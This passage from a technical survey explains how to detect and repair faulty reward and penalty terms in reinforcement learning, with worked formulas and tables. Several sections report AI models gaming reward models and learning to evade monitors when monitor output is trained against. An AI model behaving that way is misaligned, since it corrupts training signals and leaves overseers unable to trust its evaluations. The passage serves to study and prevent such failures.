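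Rewards learned from demonstrations or preferences stayed noisy after the same treatment. Since the method could remove known shaping cleanly, Jenner and Gleave conclude that the noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards. The method needs only the reward function's outputs, so it works however the function is coded. But it treats two rewards with the same optimal policies as equivalent, even if an agent learns much more easily from one of them.

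### Reward canonicalization

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove shaping without solving for a potential. They convert a reward R into a canonical form,

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Any potential-based part cancels, so a pure shaping term becomes zero for every move.

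The EPIC distance between two rewards is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between their canonical forms. It ranges from 0 to 1. A designer could use it to compare a penalty in the training code with a simple reference version. The distance is 0 if the two agree apart from shaping and a positive scale factor, and 1 if the code has reversed the sign. Because the distance ignores scale, this test would not detect a penalty that is a thousand times too small.

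The average includes moves that are impossible in the task. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that a learned reward may give inaccurate values for such moves. The least-squares split, by contrast, uses only possible moves. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), some shaping can also remain if the sampled next states have a different average potential from the sampled starting states.

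Gleave and colleagues prove that the EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much return an agent loses by optimizing one instead of the other, if the sampled moves cover those that agents optimizing either reward would make. But the limit also depends on the size of the rewards. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of this type is sound, so a small EPIC distance doesn't guarantee that the loss is small compared with the gap between the best and worst possible returns.

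### Optimizing the penalty alone

A small model also lets the designer set the task reward to zero and find the policy with the highest total penalty term. In the thirty-step example, where the penalty term is -1 for each step and -10 for a crash, that policy crashes immediately. If the step penalty applies only to movement, the policy stands still.

A harmless agent should avoid every penalty, so standing still isn't necessarily a fault. But it is the behavior to expect when the agent rarely earns the task reward, as in *RLVP*'s penalty-only runs. The designer can also use this check to work out how large the task reward must be to outweigh the penalties for doing the task.

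The test misses offsetting, because offsetting begins only after the agent has completed its task. With the inaction baseline, an agent that ignores the vase on the conveyor belt gets no penalty. The designer should therefore run the test again, allowing only policies that complete the task. Among those that take the vase off the belt, the policy with the smallest penalty then puts it back.

A related method can search every situation the model allows. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents the car and its reward function as linked diagrams of states and transitions. A program then checks rules such as "no reward may increase once a situation is unsafe". If a rule fails, the program returns a counterexample, which the designer can use to correct the reward before training. The program checks only the rules the designer wrote.

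### Scripted episodes

A formula can be correct on paper but wrong in the code, and scoring hand-made episodes with the actual reward code can expose the error. The designer writes one good episode and several copies that each differ in one respect. In one copy the agent commits an added violation, and in others it ends the episode early, stands idle, repeats a rewarded step or undoes the result. If any copy has a higher return than the original, either the reward has a fault or the designer was wrong about which episode is better. Gao and colleagues ran a test of this kind with padded math solutions.

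Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks some episodes, the reward function ranks them by return, and the coefficient measures the agreement:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

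In a driving example, a safe trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A policy that crashes on 10% of trips has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer staying parked. The two rankings match on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Raising the crash penalty above 90 would correct the order.

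The coefficient can be high despite a dangerous reversal if most pairs are easy to rank, so the designer should also read the list of disagreements. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the score as long as the compared episodes start in the same state and the potential is zero at terminal states.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had experience in reinforcement learning. Each person chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world where an agent has to find food and water. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without help, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% with both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. Coefficients computed from 12 ranked episodes correlated strongly with those computed from 1,200. But episodes that cover only part of the task can miss faults elsewhere, and the test used a single simple task.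 *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the coefficient from adjusting rewards to learning them.

The designer can also use scripted data to test the learning algorithm. Running the four speeding deliveries through the normalization step shows the sign flip in the update before any training. For a KL penalty, the designer can build the two-token example, apply the average update and check whether the probability of the underused token rises, or falls as it would with k3 in the reward.

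### Monitoring during training

Some flips appear only after an agent has learned enough to exploit them. The training program should log each reward term separately, because the total reward can rise while the penalties get worse. It should also record how often each penalty term is positive and how often the algorithm gives a penalized sample a positive advantage. A sudden change in either number is a reason to inspect episodes. The program should also count the target behavior using code separate from the penalty code.

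*When LLM Reward Design Fails* uses an automatic alarm. A language model writes a reward function for a grid-world task, and an agent trains on it for 500 episodes. The alarm goes off if the mean shaped reward is above 0.5 while the agent succeeds in fewer than 20% of episodes. The language model then revises the function for up to three rounds before a full run of 3,000 episodes.

In one task, the agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One reward function added 0.02 for every forward step, so the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. Average success was 2.3% without shaping, 58.3% with the first generated reward and 97.6% after revision.

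The alarm accounts for only part of the improvement. When the first attempt also included the same advice about common faults, none of six comparisons across models and tasks showed a statistically significant gain from revision. In a small test on another task, switching off the alarm raised success from 71% to 100%. The alarm also failed on simulated running. That task has no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero, while the mean reward was about 2,000. As a result, the alarm went off in every round and the language model removed useful terms.

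High reward alone is not evidence of a fault, since good answers earn it too (*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, 2026). The independent measure matters more. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used external benchmarks as the independent measure. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on counseling and creative writing, with rewards from models of human preferences.

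The Dynalize method adds penalties during the run. Every five steps, a second language model reviews 32 responses, their scores, and whether training is reinforcing them. It can propose one new penalty for a behavior that the reward model seems to favor. A judge checks every response against the current list of penalties, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward. Dynalize removes a penalty once the sampled responses no longer trigger it.

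The table gives averages for the last 50 steps.

| Training reward | Counseling, reward model score | Counseling, benchmark | Writing, reward model score | Writing, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 1.00 | 3.39 | 12.19 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 0.92 | 3.84 | 10.93 | 60.8 |

In both tasks, the run with the higher reward model score did worse on the benchmark. Without the penalties, about 60% of counseling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Baldo and colleagues also retrained the counseling reward model on about 15,000 new comparisons that targeted the exploits they had found. The new model was also exploited, mostly in different ways.

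Dynalize can penalize a behavior only after it has appeared, and a late penalty may have little effect. If the penalty applies to all 16 responses in a comparison group, it cancels out.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) shows why the independent measure should stay out of the training signal. After models trained with a monitor's output as a direct loss penalty, the monitor flagged none of a fixed set of 278 responses that exploited the reward. This happened with four kinds of monitor and three random seeds. When the monitor's output was part of the reward instead, two of the monitors still flagged nearly all of these responses.

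The monitoring has to cover the whole run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that comparing only the start and end can show that an exploit exists but not when it began. In its three successful cases, an automated auditor sampled the whole run, found the interval in which the pattern appeared, and then narrowed it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes merged during the run, even though the training environments had been audited in advance. The fixes covered many kinds of fault, including tasks that leaked their own answers.

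### What each repair costs

The delivery robot example shows how the common repairs differ. The table gives the total penalty term over an episode, with β = 1 and no discounting. The last two columns give the totals for the two ways down the ramp, at 3 meters per second for 20 seconds or at 6 meters per second for 1 second.

| Penalty | Stand still for 20 s | Reverse at 3 m/s for 20 s | Careful descent | Reckless descent |
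|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, −(velocity − 2) | +40 | +100 | −20 | −4 |
| Clamped at zero | 0 | 0 | −20 | −4 |
| Absolute value of (velocity − 2) | −40 | −100 | −20 | −4 |
| Clamped, ignoring direction | 0 | −20 | −20 | −4 |
| Potential-based version of the row above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changed baseline, ignoring direction | 0 | −20 | 0 | −3 |
| Hard limit of 2 m/s | allowed | blocked | blocked | blocked |

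A clamp takes one line of code and removes the reward for standing still, but it doesn't penalize any velocity below the cutoff, including reversing too fast. Taking the absolute value of the penalty does penalize reversing, but it also penalizes standing still and driving slowly, because it makes exactly 2 meters per second the ideal. It suits quantities that are harmful when either too high or too low. Here it is better to measure speed regardless of direction, then apply the clamp.

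None of these three repairs fixes the ramp, where the reckless descent still has the smaller penalty, because they change the sign of the term, while the flip on the ramp occurs in the return.

The potential-based, or telescoping, version removes the advantage of the reckless descent by removing the deterrent altogether, so it suits only hints.

Changing the baseline fixes the problem on the ramp. The penalty now starts at 2 meters per second or the slowest speed the brakes can hold, whichever is higher. With 10 points for the delivery, the careful descent scores 10 and the reckless one scores −3. However, the designer has to know the slope and what the brakes can do, and the robot may gain by choosing a steeper route where the limit is higher.

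A hard limit doesn't need a penalty weight and adds no reward for the agent to exploit. But it requires a reliable check before each action and at least one permitted action in every state. On the ramp, no action is permitted, because the brakes can't hold the robot to 2 meters per second. If the system responds by ending the run, ending early may again be the agent's best choice. A Lagrangian penalty avoids this problem because it penalizes violations instead of forbidding them.

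The last table matches the main mechanisms with the cheapest check likely to reveal each one and a possible repair.

| Mechanism | Cheapest revealing check | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The harm measure can go below zero | Work out its range and neutral value | Correct the measurement, then clamp |
| Shaping rewards certain endings | Evaluate the potential at every ending | Set it to zero wherever an episode ends |
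| Shaping and learner discount differently | Compare the two constants in the code | Use one shared constant |
| Crashing costs less than finishing | Compare the returns of the longest trip and an immediate crash | Lower the step penalty or raise the crash penalty |
| Doing nothing has the highest return | Compute the indifference point | Raise the task reward and penalize specific actions |
| The agent prevents changes it didn't cause | Script an episode in which someone else changes the scene | Replace the starting-state baseline with inaction |
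| The agent undoes its own work | Minimize the penalty among policies that complete the task | Use a stepwise baseline or reward the finished state |
| The KL estimate goes negative | Compare the sampler's settings with the model's full distribution | Sample from the full distribution |
| The KL penalty pushes the wrong way | Apply one average update to a two-token model | Use k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss |
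| Group comparison reinforces a violation | Compute advantages for a group with no clean response | Never give a violation a positive advantage |
| Extra reasoning steps earn reward | Score a solution with added padding | Apply Clip and Delta to the step scores |
| The constraint multiplier goes negative | Calculate one update at a cost below the limit | Cut the multiplier off at zero after every update |
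| The repetition penalty raises a score | Test it on a token with a negative score | Subtract a constant instead of dividing |
| The encoder gains from a classifier that is confidently wrong | Compare the encoder's loss at chance and below it | Aim for the attribute's overall proportions |
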